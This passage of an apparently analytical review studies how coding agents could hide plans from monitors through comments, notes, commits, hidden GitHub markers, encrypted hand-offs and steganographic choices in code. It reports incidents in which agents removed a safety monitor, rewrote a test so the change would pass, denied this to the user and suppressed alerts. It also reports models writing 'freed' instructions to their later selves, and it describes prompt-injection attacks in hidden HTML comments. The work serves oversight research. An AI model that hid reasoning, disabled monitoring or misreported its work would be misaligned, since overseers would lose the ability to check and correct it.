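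Imani and colleagues then recorded the internal states of three Qwen models while the models processed Java code with and without comments, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier gave them a direction in the model's internal space that represents the presence of a comment. By shifting the states along or against that direction, they could make the model behave more as if comments were present or absent, without changing the text. Performance changes ranged from a 90% drop to a 67% gain, depending on the model and the task. Models evidently represent comments as distinct from code, and this affects their performance. But the method manipulates the general idea of a comment, not the content of a particular one, so the results don't show whether a model is taking an intermediate result from a comment.

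Identifiers may matter more than comments. According to Imani and colleagues, Nikiema and colleagues disguised programs in a controlled way, then asked models to describe them or restore the originals. The models relied heavily on descriptive variable names and on undisguised literal values, such as numbers and strings written directly in the code. Including comments made no significant difference. One advantage of a name such as `days_in_month` over a comment is that it appears again each time the program uses the value.

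Other programmers had chosen these names, so a model that needs sensible names to understand their code isn't necessarily storing its own reasoning in names. An experimenter could test for this by renaming the agent's variables halfway through a task. If the agent does as well with a synonym but worse when `days_in_month` becomes `v7`, it was relying on the name's ordinary meaning. If it does worse even with a good synonym, the name may have held something that a reader would miss. The answer also affects how much defences that rename identifiers or strip comments would hinder the agent's honest work, since they could remove text it needs.

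### Text that helps only by being there

Text might help a model reason even if its content is useless. A Transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer text gives it more computation. Writing import lines takes little of the model's capacity, so some of the rest could go to a different problem, leaving results in internal states that later tokens can use. Text that serves this purpose is called filler. Code contains a lot of potential filler because much of it is boilerplate, standard passages that vary little between projects.

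In the model's architecture, an intermediate result can get back to the first layer only through the token the model writes. Boilerplate filler is the same whatever the result, so it cannot carry one back. Filler could let a model consider more possibilities in parallel, but it would not allow a longer chain of dependent steps. It should be nearly useless for a task like computing MD5 by hand, where each step needs the numbers from the one before.

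The comment experiments give no evidence that extra text helps by itself. Random text of the same length as a good comment lowered pass@1 by 17.9 points. Halving the length of a correct comment made one model slightly worse and the other slightly better. When Pan and colleagues forbade comments, Mistral Small's programs shrank by 43% and MiMo-V2-Flash's grew by 46%, but neither model's score changed significantly.

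This evidence is indirect and mostly concerns small models. Random text confuses models as well as carrying no useful information, so the harm it does could hide a modest benefit from the extra computation. A proper test would put varying amounts of familiar boilerplate before the difficult part of a program and check whether accuracy rises with length alone, in both strong and weak models.

If filler did help the model reason, it would be harder to monitor than encoded reasoning, which contains a message that somebody might decode. Filler has no hidden message because the computation stays inside the model. Rewording the text would preserve the effect as long as the length stayed about the same, so only shortening or removing it would make a difference.

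### Problems that a model solves without writing

Filler is one way to reason without readable text. A sufficiently capable model may not need even filler, and that possibility matters more for oversight. Researchers usually express this no-CoT capability as a time horizon. They estimate how long a skilled person would need for each problem, then find the length at which the model succeeds about half the time when it answers directly.

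On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models that AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes at most. Both times estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the models took. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported the figures on 3 December in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

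*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar horizon from a separate measurement on a broader set of tasks, including puzzles and exercises that require looking up one fact after another. Its estimate runs from 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the set, leaving few failures to show where its limit is. The post also quotes AISI's figure for mathematics as 30 minutes, not 40. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but the jump is harder to doubt. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that the horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

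Two causes stand out in the November 2026 study by OpenAI. One is lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model after training on large amounts of text and before any further training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity plausibly matters because people often write down a result without the steps that led to it, so predicting the next word well sometimes means working out those steps internally.

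In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that perplexity and no-CoT capability are strongly correlated. This is troubling because base-model training aims to lower perplexity, so developers could build a model that reasons silently without intending to. draganover calls on every leading company to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

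The other cause is architecture. Researchers call how far a model can compute in a single step its depth (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change that extends this depth by letting OpenAI's models compute for longer before each token of the chain of thought. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped Transformer, which runs through the same layers several times for each token.

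Looping weakens the necessity argument. Suppose that each layer can perform one step in a chain where every step depends on the one before. A model with 50 layers must then write at least 20 tokens to work through 1,000 steps. If it goes through its layers four times per token, 5 tokens are enough. Real models don't fit this arithmetic exactly, but the more a model computes between tokens, the less of its reasoning it has to write down, whether in the chain of thought or in a comment.

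The dummy tool experiment showed that most models still gain a great deal from writing. Also, 40 minutes of competition mathematics does not translate directly into 40 minutes of programming, where much of the time is spent learning how an unfamiliar system behaves.

Small decisions, however, may not require written reasoning. A programmer would need a few minutes to trace the billing error to the number 31, and less than that to notice that the refund code has the same fault. A model with Astra's abilities could plausibly do both, and decide to keep quiet about the refunds, without writing any of it down. The same might be true of a longer job if it breaks up into decisions of that size, since the agent can track its progress from the past commands and results in its context. In such a session a monitor could read every comment and every thought and find no plan, because the model never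 needed to write one. But unwritten reasoning is lost once the context is gone, so a model that wants to act on an old plan must either work it out again or have left it in a file.

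## Plans passed on through notes, commits and hidden markers

Coding agents routinely leave plans in files because many jobs are too long for one context window. Building a whole application may take dozens of sessions, each starting with an empty context. Without notes, the agent would have to work out from the code alone what earlier sessions had tried and what was still missing. Developers therefore give the agent external memory, text stored outside the context window that it can open later. This is usually a progress file, a task list and the project's commit history.

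In the billing project, `notes.md` could do this job by warning a later agent about the refund code.

### One cycle of notes

Anthropic described a setup of this kind in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025). Its engineers had asked Claude to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many sessions, and it tended to fail in two ways. Sometimes Claude attempted too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. At other times, Claude saw in a later session how much already worked and declared the job finished.

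Anthropic's solution starts with a session that only prepares the project. The agent writes a list of features, more than 200 in this case, and marks them all as failing. It also creates a script that starts the application, a log called `claude-progress.txt` and a first commit. A commit is a saved snapshot of the project with a message about what changed, and a program called Git keeps these snapshots in order. Each later session then goes through the same cycle:

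1. The agent reads the log and the recent commit messages to find out what earlier sessions did.
2. It picks an unfinished feature from the list, starts the application and checks that the basics still work.
3. It builds the feature, tests it and marks it as passing.
4. It commits the code and adds a summary of its work to the log.
5. The session ends, its context disappears, and a fresh session begins at step 1.

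The agent may change only the pass or fail entry for each feature. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because Claude was less likely to rewrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document.

This arrangement meets three of the four conditions for a hidden reasoning channel by design. The agent writes down its plan, a later session reads it, and the developer set this up because it helps. Anthropic's evidence that it helps is an engineering account of what went wrong without notes, so it doesn't measure how much they help. The arrangement normally doesn't meet the remaining condition, which concerns the monitor, because an action-only monitor can read the log.

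A monitor that reviews each session separately could still miss concealment that carries over from one session to the next. Suppose the first billing agent decides to conceal the refund error and writes only "Refunds: out of scope" in the log. The second agent reads this and leaves the refund code alone. Its chain of thought shows it following the project's notes, which is all it is doing. The decision to conceal the error was made in the first session, and the monitor would have to trace the log entry back to that session to find it.

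### Unrequested instructions in notes and summaries

OpenAI disclosed six cases with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026. Two involved compaction summaries, the condensed records from which an agent continues when its context window fills up. According to Outlook India's *You Are Freed*, an unreleased OpenAI model wrote instructions unrelated to its task into such summaries. In one passage, the model told its later self that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots, did not answer to companies or governments, and did not have to refuse requests. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.

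In the other case, reported in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, several instances of GPT-5.6 Sol put instructions in their summaries during training to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user. OpenAI discovered this on 9 July 2026 and the "freed" summaries on 9 August.

These are the clearest examples so far of a model using its own memory for something its developer did not want. Both are displaced reasoning, or at least displaced instructions. OpenAI described the "freed" summaries as extremely rare and warned against using its examples to estimate how often models misbehave. A summary also shows only that the model wrote the instruction. To establish that the instruction affected the model's later behavior, an investigator would have to compare what the model did next with what it does after a summary without the instruction.

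In an earlier case, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested whether an early version of Claude Opus 4 would scheme, using scenarios where deception would help it reach a goal. Anthropic's system card for the model, which was released in May 2025, reports that the early version fabricated legal documents, tried to write self-spreading programs and left hidden notes to future instances of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but advised against deploying that version.

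The setting was contrived, and the early version had a known tendency to follow harmful system prompts far too readily. Anthropic thought this at least partly explained the behavior and said it had largely corrected the fault before release. In its own tests of Claude Opus 4, it found little evidence of systematic deception or hidden goals, although the released model would still attempt blackmail in an extreme scenario. The hidden notes therefore show that a model could think of this method in 2025, but they are poor evidence of what released models do in ordinary work.

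In the summer of 2026, Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could get free of the company's internal constraints. The forum post *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* points out that "future versions" could mean the same agent later in its task, after compaction has erased part of its context. Leaving notes for that purpose is normal and intended, whatever one thinks of these particular notes. The phrase could also mean an agent on an unrelated task, and deliberately helping that agent escape its constraints would be much more worrying.

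An agent can start a shared channel without planning to, by keeping its notes where other agents can find them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note in an outside system as external memory, and other agents found it and realised they could use the same place to collaborate.

### A census of hidden text on GitHub

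Many agents now leave notes for each other on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. People use it to report problems (in "issues") and propose changes (in "pull requests"), and both have comment threads. The site hides some of this text from readers. Anything inside an HTML comment, such as this invented one, stays off the page:

```html
<!-- agent-note: worker-2 has taken this task; refunds not yet checked -->
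```

A person reading the thread sees nothing there. An agent usually receives the raw text, including the comment.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, made the first large count of such text addressed to AI. They collected every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, about 95 million, and added some 48 million items from an archive of GitHub activity that also covers comments. A program then searched these 143 million items for HTML comments and discarded the routine ones left by automated services, leaving about 4.9 million items with hidden text. One language model screened these, and a stronger one re-examined the items the first had flagged, which left 13,141.

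The remaining steps removed most of those. Projects often provide a template for new pull requests, and GitHub copies the template's guidance into each one as HTML comments. Nakibly and Babo compared the hidden text with past versions of every project's templates and found that 60% of the 13,141 items contained only template text. They reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281 findings in 435 projects, or about 16 per million items. The table shows what the text was for.

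| Use | Findings | What the hidden text does |
|---|---|---|
| First-party orchestration | 1,519 | Coordinates a project's own agents |
| Content override | 374 | Steers what an agent writes, such as the language of its reviews |
| Defensive text | 345 | Restricts visiting agents, asks them to identify themselves or sets traps for them |
| Attacks | 43 | Tries to turn somebody else's agent against that person's interests |

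Two thirds of the findings are therefore messages to a project's own agents. Agents use most of these messages to coordinate with one another. The aidevops project, for example, runs several agents that look for work in the same list of issues. An agent that wants an issue posts a hidden claim with its name, the time and a random number. It waits eight seconds and reads the thread again, and whichever agent claimed the issue first gets it. In other projects, a maintainer (a person who runs the project) or an automated script leaves an instruction for the AI reviewer.

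Nakibly and Babo checked that these markers had readers in the agent systems, the condition that odd text most often fails, by searching each project's prompts and code. In 784 of the 1,519 cases, they found a prompt or program that tells a language model how to treat the marker. In another 202, the marker was so plainly addressed to an AI that no other reader was plausible, and in the remaining 533, a script in the project's agent system parsed the marker. They discarded 526 markers that only conventional software reads and 502 for which they found no reader. Project owners, members and other insiders posted 94% of the orchestration text, and the projects' own bots posted another 3%.

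This is strong evidence that people designed the channel. The census contains no evidence that agents invented these markers to escape oversight, and anyone can look up what most of them mean because the instructions for reading them are in public code.

Orchestration findings rose from 1.9 per million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 to 10.1 in September, with most of the rise in the last month. Five projects account for 56% of all the findings, so one busy project can move the total. But the number of projects with orchestration markers also rose, from 11 to 69, so the practice itself is spreading. The true volume must be higher, because nearly half of the orchestration text was in comment threads, and the archive captures only a small sample of those.

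Some of the hidden text contains whole plans. About 11% of the content-override findings are briefs that somebody wrote for an AI and hid from the displayed page. One is in a pull request to pandas-stubs, a companion to a popular data analysis library. It is labeled as an implementation plan that human reviewers cannot see, and it describes how to split the work into five smaller pull requests. The plan is harmless, but an agent reviewing the pull request reads instructions that a human reviewer doesn't see.

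An automated monitor that receives the raw text can read all of these markers, very few of which are encoded, while a person looking at the web page sees none of them. For oversight, this reverses the usual problem with a CoT-only monitor. Nakibly and Babo also searched the README files (introductory pages) of two million popular projects for invisible characters that can spell out a message. They decoded all 1,797 places where such characters occurred. Nearly all were innocent features of emoji or of scripts such as Persian, and just one contained an instruction to agents. The census did not cover program code or commit messages, so it does not show how often agents leave notes to each other there.

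### Forged markers and a replay of the attacks

Anyone who can comment in a public thread can type a marker there. If a project's script acts on a claim or an approval without checking who posted it, an outsider can steer the project's agents. An attacker would gain most from forging markers that record an approval, a change that is ready to merge or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo found 47 such markers in 10 projects.

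The researchers did not test whether the projects check authorship, and they found no attack that copied a marker in use. The closest was a hidden note in one of Microsoft's projects. The attacker disguised it as a message to the agent that sorts incoming issues and claimed that the issue had already passed review, but invented the note's format. Because markers can be forged, an investigator who finds one in an agent's format has only weak evidence that the agent wrote it.

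Nakibly and Babo tested the 43 attacks by replaying them against five models. Each model played the targeted agent and received the full raw text, with dummy tools that recorded its attempted actions without executing them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, followed all or part of the injected instruction in 8 of the 43 cases (19%). The larger GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models never did. When the researchers removed the HTML comments and repeated the test, no model took any of the injected actions.

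The second run also served as a control, since it showed what each model would do with the same visible text. The comparison is convincing evidence that the hidden text caused the eight failures. It is weaker evidence of how often such attacks succeed in practice, because each model gave only one response and the prompts only approximated those of real projects. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, which stopped the attack but also left the legitimate task undone.

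Stripping every HTML comment would also break the 1,519 markers that projects use on purpose. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author, so that agents receive hidden text only from a project's own members and bots. That would block hidden text from outsiders, but not an unwanted instruction from one of the project's own agents.

### Instructions from one agent to another

Agents also pass on plans directly. A main agent can divide a job into parts and assign each part to a subagent, another instance that works in its own context and reports back. The subagent has no memory of the conversation so far, so it knows only what the main agent includes in the instructions and what it can find in the files.

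Since early June 2026, some Codex users have been unable to read the instructions that agents pass to each other. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that the session history now contains an unreadable string where the task description used to be. At the time of the report, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always encrypted their instructions, while the smaller Luna still sent them unencrypted. One developer filed a bug report asking OpenAI to keep a readable copy on the user's computer. Others complained that hand-offs failed because the receiving agent could not decrypt the instructions.

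OpenAI gave no reason for the change. Some users suspected that the company wanted to stop competitors from training models on the text. The Decoder wrote that privacy was an equally plausible reason, since OpenAI already encrypts other intermediate results passed between requests.

The model writes its instruction in ordinary language and the surrounding software encrypts it afterwards, so this encryption is unrelated to encoded reasoning. OpenAI can presumably still read the text, as it can with encrypted reasoning. But a customer's own monitor cannot read the main agent's instruction, much as if the agents had a private language.

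An incident inside OpenAI shows why the exact wording of a hand-off matters. On 6 October 2026, a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to move some software to a new design, using existing code as a reference. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, another agent had already told Astra never to disable the program's safety monitor. When Astra passed the work to a subagent, it loosened this requirement to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. Astra and the subagent both took that as permission to leave the monitor out.

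The subagent removed the monitor. It also replaced a test that required the monitor to be present with one that required it to be absent, so the project's checks would pass with the change. Astra then told the user that the job was complete and left out the monitor's removal. The user asked about this specifically, and Astra denied it.

A hand-off also went wrong in an incident three days earlier. A researcher had told an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol not to post in Slack, the company's chat service, while it searched there for employee feedback. The safety monitor later stalled, and the agent assigned a subagent to fix it. At first both agreed that the ban did not apply to automatic safety alerts. The main agent then reversed this decision and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received an alert.

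Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected both incidents on the day they happened. The company has not concluded that the agents meant to evade monitoring. They may have misunderstood the monitor's purpose and put the assigned task first. Astra's false answer about its change is harder to excuse, but it doesn't show why the agent made the change. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It plans to rerun the agents many times from the same point and examine the models' internal states. It has also instructed the automatic reviewer that checks all internal Codex work to block attempts to disable monitoring.

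A requirement became weaker as one agent passed it to the next in plain English, without any code or hidden message. A reader could have noticed this by comparing the two versions. OpenAI had both, but a customer whose Codex agent encrypted its hand-off would have only the original request and the finished change.

### What commits preserve

Commit history can supply some of the missing text. Since a commit is a snapshot, it keeps whatever was in the files at that moment, and a later commit that deletes a note leaves the earlier snapshot intact. Suppose that the billing agent had saved its work in three steps:

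```text
a41f  Start on billing error             (adds notes.md)
c07e  Charge for actual days in month    (changes the billing file)
e92b  Clean up                           (deletes notes.md)
```

A colleague who reviews only the finished change sees a corrected function and no notes, but anyone who opens the first commit can read the whole notes file, including the line about refunds. The commit history also shows that the agent knew of the possible refund error before it wrote its final report.

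Git keeps only what the agent commits, so a scratch file that the agent creates and deletes between two commits never enters the history. Many projects also "squash" a pull request when they accept it, which combines its commits into one. If the agent committed notes and then deleted them within that pull request, they don't appear in the main history. GitHub usually still lists the original commits on the pull request's page, but reviewers have little reason to look there when the final change seems fine.

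An agent may also explain itself in commit messages. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub projects. In the typical project, the median message from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was 73 words long, compared with 10 words for people working on the same projects in the same period. The researchers measured the messages' length but did not examine them for reasoning, so the extra words may only describe the change in more detail. Even so, an investigator has far more text to work with than a human programmer would normally leave.

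It is often unclear who wrote a commit. Agents can sign their commits, for example with a line naming Claude as co-author, but the signature is optional. Claude Code lets users replace it with any text, and Cursor, a competing tool, lets them turn it off. Horikawa and colleagues therefore removed the signatures and tested whether a program could still recognise the agents' work.

The best detector gave a random agent commit a higher score than a random human one about 86% of the time. Most of the signal came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change, and less came from the code itself. The detector would be useful for ranking commits for review, but it is poor at identifying agents because only about 6% of the commits came from them. At most a third of the commits that a detector flagged carried an agent's signature. The true share from agents may be somewhat higher,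 because every commit without a recognised signature was counted as human, and some of those probably came from agents.

Detectors did even worse on agents that were not in their training data. One that relied on the words in the message and the code scored 52% on the same ranking measure for Claude Code, where guessing would score 50%. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that developers of coding agents should record authorship when the agent makes the commit, because nobody can reliably recover it later. To trace a plan across several sessions, an investigator would need that record to identify the session as well as the agent, so that a sentence in a deleted note could be matched to the transcript in which the agent wrote it.

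## How much hidden information code can carry

If an agent leaves a plan for a later agent in a notes file, anyone who opens the file can read it. To hide the plan from a monitor that reads everything, the agent would have to encode it in choices that look ordinary, and a program contains a limited number of those. That number can be roughly estimated with simple arithmetic.

### Bits and free choices

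One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The order of the two import lines in the billing program carries one bit because there are two possible orders and either would look normal to a reader. In general, a free choice among *n* equally natural options carries log₂(*n*) bits, so four options carry two bits and eight carry three. Bits from separate choices add up because the numbers of options multiply. For example, a choice among four names and another among eight make 32 combinations, or five bits.

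Options are seldom equally natural, however. The measure that allows for this is entropy, the average information in a choice:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each option. Entropy equals log₂(*n*) when all *n* options are equally likely and is lower otherwise. If a programmer writes `x += 1` nineteen times out of twenty and `x = x + 1` once, the choice has an entropy of 0.29 bits. An agent with the same habit could encode a full bit in each choice by using each form half the time, but its code would soon look different from its usual code.

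### Cachin's test of security

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave this trade-off a precise form. The setting is an old puzzle about two prisoners who plan an escape by letter. A warden reads every letter and will move them to a stricter prison at the first sign of a hidden message. The warden knows their method but not their secret key, and has to decide whether a letter came from the distribution of innocent covers, P_C, or from the distribution of covers with a payload, P_S. Cachin measures the distance between the two by their relative entropy:

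D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(*c*) log₂ [P_C(*c*) / P_S(*c*)]

The sum runs over all possible covers *c*. If the distance is at most ε, the system is "ε-secure". If it is zero, the system is perfectly secure, and the warden can do no better than guess.

Under this definition, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least 2^−ε of the hidden messages, which is 93% when ε is 0.1. Over 100 independent letters at the same ε, that guaranteed minimum drops to about one in a thousand. The guarantee would weaken in the same way for a coding agent that hid something in every commit.

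How much information code can hide depends on what counts as normal code. Cachin points out that a stream of random bits can hide any message with perfect security by this definition if random bits are the normal cover, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. For a coding agent, normal code is what the model usually writes in the same project.

### Where a program leaves room

Comments leave the most room for hidden information because compilers ignore them, they can't make tests fail, and they are written in ordinary language. In *CODE ACROSTIC*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that deleting comments from generated code greatly weakened the hidden marks that existing methods add to show the code's origin. This suggests that much of the room for these marks was in the comments. The main constraints are social, since a comment has to be relevant to the code beside it and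 many project maintainers want few comments.

An identifier's name can carry roughly four bits, based on how much developers vary in the names they choose. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) estimates the chance that two developers would give the same thing the same name by summing the squares of each name's share of the answers. The median was 6.9% in that study, 4.9% in *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) and 6.0% in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024). Seventeen equally likely names would match about 6% of the time, and a choice among them carries about four bits. These studies measure variation between different developers, though, and a single model given the same task twice probably repeats itself far more often. The model also can't rename anything that the tests or other files refer to, which leaves mainly the local names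 inside a function, and the project's style usually determines their capitals and underscores.

Independent lines can go in any order, so *n* of them allow *n*! arrangements, a number that grows very quickly. But few lines are independent, because a line that uses a value must come after the line that computes it. Many projects also run a tool that sorts import lines, which would erase the message in the billing agent's two imports. Programmers can also choose between equivalent expressions, such as `a < b` and `b > a`, and each choice carries at most one bit. Style checkers reject some of these forms, and others look odd.

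Layout covers spaces, blank lines, line breaks and the type of quotation mark. A file may contain hundreds of such choices, but an automatic formatter replaces them all with one standard form. If a project runs a formatter on every commit, layout can carry almost no hidden information. *MATRIX* (2026) reports that reformatting defeated an earlier marking scheme because some of the scheme's rules concerned formatting.

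Invisible characters can hide a practically unlimited amount of information. They take up no space on the screen, so a comment that looks short could hold a whole plan. Python accepts them in comments and strings but rejects them in most other places. However, they fail Cachin's test about as badly as possible. Innocent code hardly ever contains long runs of them, and a simple search finds them, as Nakibly and Babo showed across two million projects.

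### A worked count

Suppose the billing agent writes a longer function with eight local names, five statements that could go in any order, and ten places where two forms are equivalent. The third column of the table is for the case where all options are equally natural, and the last column is for the case where the agent habitually prefers some of them.

| Choice | Combinations | Bits, options equally likely | Bits, with habits |
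|---|---|---|---|
| Eight local names, four alternatives each | 65,536 | 16 | 10.9 |
| Order of five independent statements | 120 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Ten two-way style choices | 1,024 | 10 | 2.9 |
| Total | about 8 billion | 32.9 | 18.2 |

There are eight billion ways to write the same function, so an agent's choice among them can carry only about 33 bits. That is enough for four characters of text at the usual eight bits each, such as the word "hold".

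The plain comment from the start, "Tests only cover February. Leave refunds wrong and don't mention it," has 68 characters, or 544 bits, and would fill 17 such functions. Compression could shorten it a good deal, but the writer and the reader would need the same method. Agreeing on a list of plans in advance would shorten the message much more. With 16 plans on the list, the agent only has to pass on a number from 1 to 16, which takes four bits, and two of the function's eight local names are enough for that. The list then holds the content of the plan, and it must be either in what the model has learned or in a file that a monitor could read. These figures don't show whether models can encode and decode such messages without help.

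The last column assumes that the agent picks its usual name 70% of the time and each of the three others 10%, puts the five statements in the most obvious order half the time, and uses its usual form in 95% of the two-way choices. These percentages are invented, but such habits are normal. In one of the naming experiments, 40 people named a variable for the current location of an elevator and produced 17 different names. Those names would carry 4.1 bits if all were equally popular, but 17 of the 40 people chose the same one, so the capacity was between 2.2 and 3.3 bits.

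The agent could send all 33 bits by ignoring its habits and using every option equally often, but this would make the payload easier to detect. Cachin's paper shows that the entropy of a choice among *n* options, plus its relative entropy to a choice in which all options are equally likely, always equals log₂(*n*). The 14.7 bits that the agent gains over its natural 18.2 are therefore the relative entropy between its usual code and its code with a payload. At that level, Cachin's bound guarantees only that the warden will miss 0.004% of functions with a payload, which is almost no protection. To detect the payload this way, a monitor would need to know the agent's habits, which an overseer could estimate by having the same model write many functions.

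### What code watermarks achieve

Research on watermarking has measured how much hidden information code can carry. A code watermark hides a short identifier in a program so that its owner can later prove which person or model produced it. The mark should survive attempts to remove it, which makes the designers' task harder than a scheming agent's. But their task is also easier in that software with a secret key inserts the mark, and they may not mind if the code becomes a little awkward. The results are therefore better evidence of how many bits code can hold than of how many it can hold without anyone noticing.

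Hiding information in code is difficult. According to *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025), a model's next-token predictions are nearly certain in coding, which leaves little room for a watermark. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *RoCoMark* that changing a single token can stop a program from compiling or alter what it does. Existing theory does not fully cover text this predictable. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) discusses an earlier scheme that needs a fixed share of tokens to have entropy on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 17 bits for 100,000 tokens. The paper examines whether a robust and undetectable watermark is possible when nearly every token has only about one bit of entropy.

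A single function usually carries only a few hidden bits. *Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations* (2023), which introduced SrcMarker, tested 2 to 8 bits per function and attributed the limit to how few lines a function has. SrcMarker carries longer marks by splitting them into pieces of about 4 bits and putting each piece in a different function. Zhang and colleagues compared SrcMarker with two newer schemes on short Python programs that nobody had altered. The table shows the percentage of hidden bits that each scheme read back correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

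| Bits hidden | SrcMarker | RoSeMary | RoCoMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 92.0 | 95.2 | 97.4 |
| 6 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 98.7 |
| 8 | 78.4 | 82.0 | 91.2 |

Errors reduce capacity more than these percentages suggest. If they occur at random, each hidden bit carries 1 − H bits of information, where H is the binary entropy of the error rate. By this formula, RoCoMark conveys about 4.6 bits of information when it hides eight bits, less than the 5.4 it conveys when it hides only six. The two older schemes always convey fewer than 3.

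*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) found more room by working on whole files. Its method hides two bits in each variable by writing the name in one of four styles, and one bit in each place where Python allows two equivalent forms. On average, human-written files of about 41 lines had room for 35 bits, 59-line files by the model Llama 4 had room for 52, and 109-line files by GPT-4.1 had room for 92, all a little under one bit per line. Files of about 460 lines had room for less than half a bit per line. The watermark uses part of this room for redundancy and carries a 24-bit identifier.

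These numbers are close to the 33 bits in the invented function, but most of the bits would be hard to hide. In the researchers' example, the variable `num_val` becomes `NumVal` and the test `num_val <= 1` becomes `1 >= NumVal`. A function that mixes four naming styles would puzzle a reviewer. If the project requires one style, the names can't carry any bits, and the 41-line file can hold about 11 bits instead of 35. Choi and colleagues tested whether the mark survives attacks, not whether a reader would notice it.

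Automatic formatting does not remove these marks. Choi and colleagues' method lost no bits to changes in spacing, comments or import order, because it reads the program's structure and ignores those details. *Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement* (2026) hides 64 bits in the locations of a project's modules and leaves the text of the files alone. Reformatting, import sorting and comment removal caused no errors, but moving the modules damages the mark.

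Rewriting by another language model destroys much more of the hidden information. When Choi and colleagues asked four capable models to refactor the marked files, between 0% and 1.6% of the identifiers survived. A fifth, weaker model, GPT-3.5, left 32.8% intact because it often changed only some of the names. Zhang and colleagues trained RoCoMark specifically to withstand rewriting, but it still recovered only 75.3% of its bits correctly afterwards. At that accuracy, a four-bit mark carries less than one bit of information per function.

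### 67 bits or 2 in the same reply

How much a text can carry also depends on what the sender can see and control. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, started from one 67-token reply about debugging a data pipeline and encoded messages in two ways. In the first, a program had access to the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token. At every position it picked one of the eight most likely tokens based on the next bit of the message, producing a new reply of the same length that carried 67 bits. In the second, a program could only replace words in the finished text with synonyms from a shared list, such as "begin" for "start", and the result carried 2 bits.

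The synonym method never did much better, carrying one to four bits per reply, and 52 of the 160 replies in the experiment contained no suitable word. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) explains that a sender who chooses every token can draw on the whole vocabulary each time, while one who edits an existing text can only make changes in the few places where a substitute fits.

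Even with full access, 67 bits is more than such a reply can hide well. The program forced a bit through every token, including those where the model had only one sensible continuation. Another reply from the same experiment contained "pro Crastination" and "schedulING". *L² · M = C² Large Language Models Are Covert Channels* (Gaure, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) measured how much choice a small Llama model had when telling a humorous story in the manner of Shakespeare. The entropy averaged 1.15 bits per token, and about 40% of the tokens offered no choice at all. With the paper's simple encoding method, the output began to pass as normal in statistical tests only when it carried less than 0.5 hidden bits per token. Most code would allow fewer hidden bits per token than this story.

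Better methods can come close to the limit set by entropy. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports using around 100% of the available entropy. But the limit is often low. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) notes that large language models tend towards low entropy, which severely restricts how much hidden information they can carry. In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, Norelli and Bronstein (2025) hid whole paragraphs in unrelated ones, such as a political attack in a recipe. Their method needs the model's scores for all possible next tokens, and the sender and receiver must run the same model under identical conditions.

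An agent writing ordinary code does not have this kind of access. The model computes the probabilities, but separate software picks the token, usually with some randomness, and the agent sees only the result. It can decide to call a variable `days_in_month`, but it can't look up that this name ranked third and take the fourth instead. Dimgba and Williams give two situations in which a sender would have the necessary access. In both, the sender is an outside attacker, who either has a copy of the model and replaces its replies or has taken control of the software that picks the tokens. A coding agent is much closer to the synonym case, where the sender works with finished words and a shared list.

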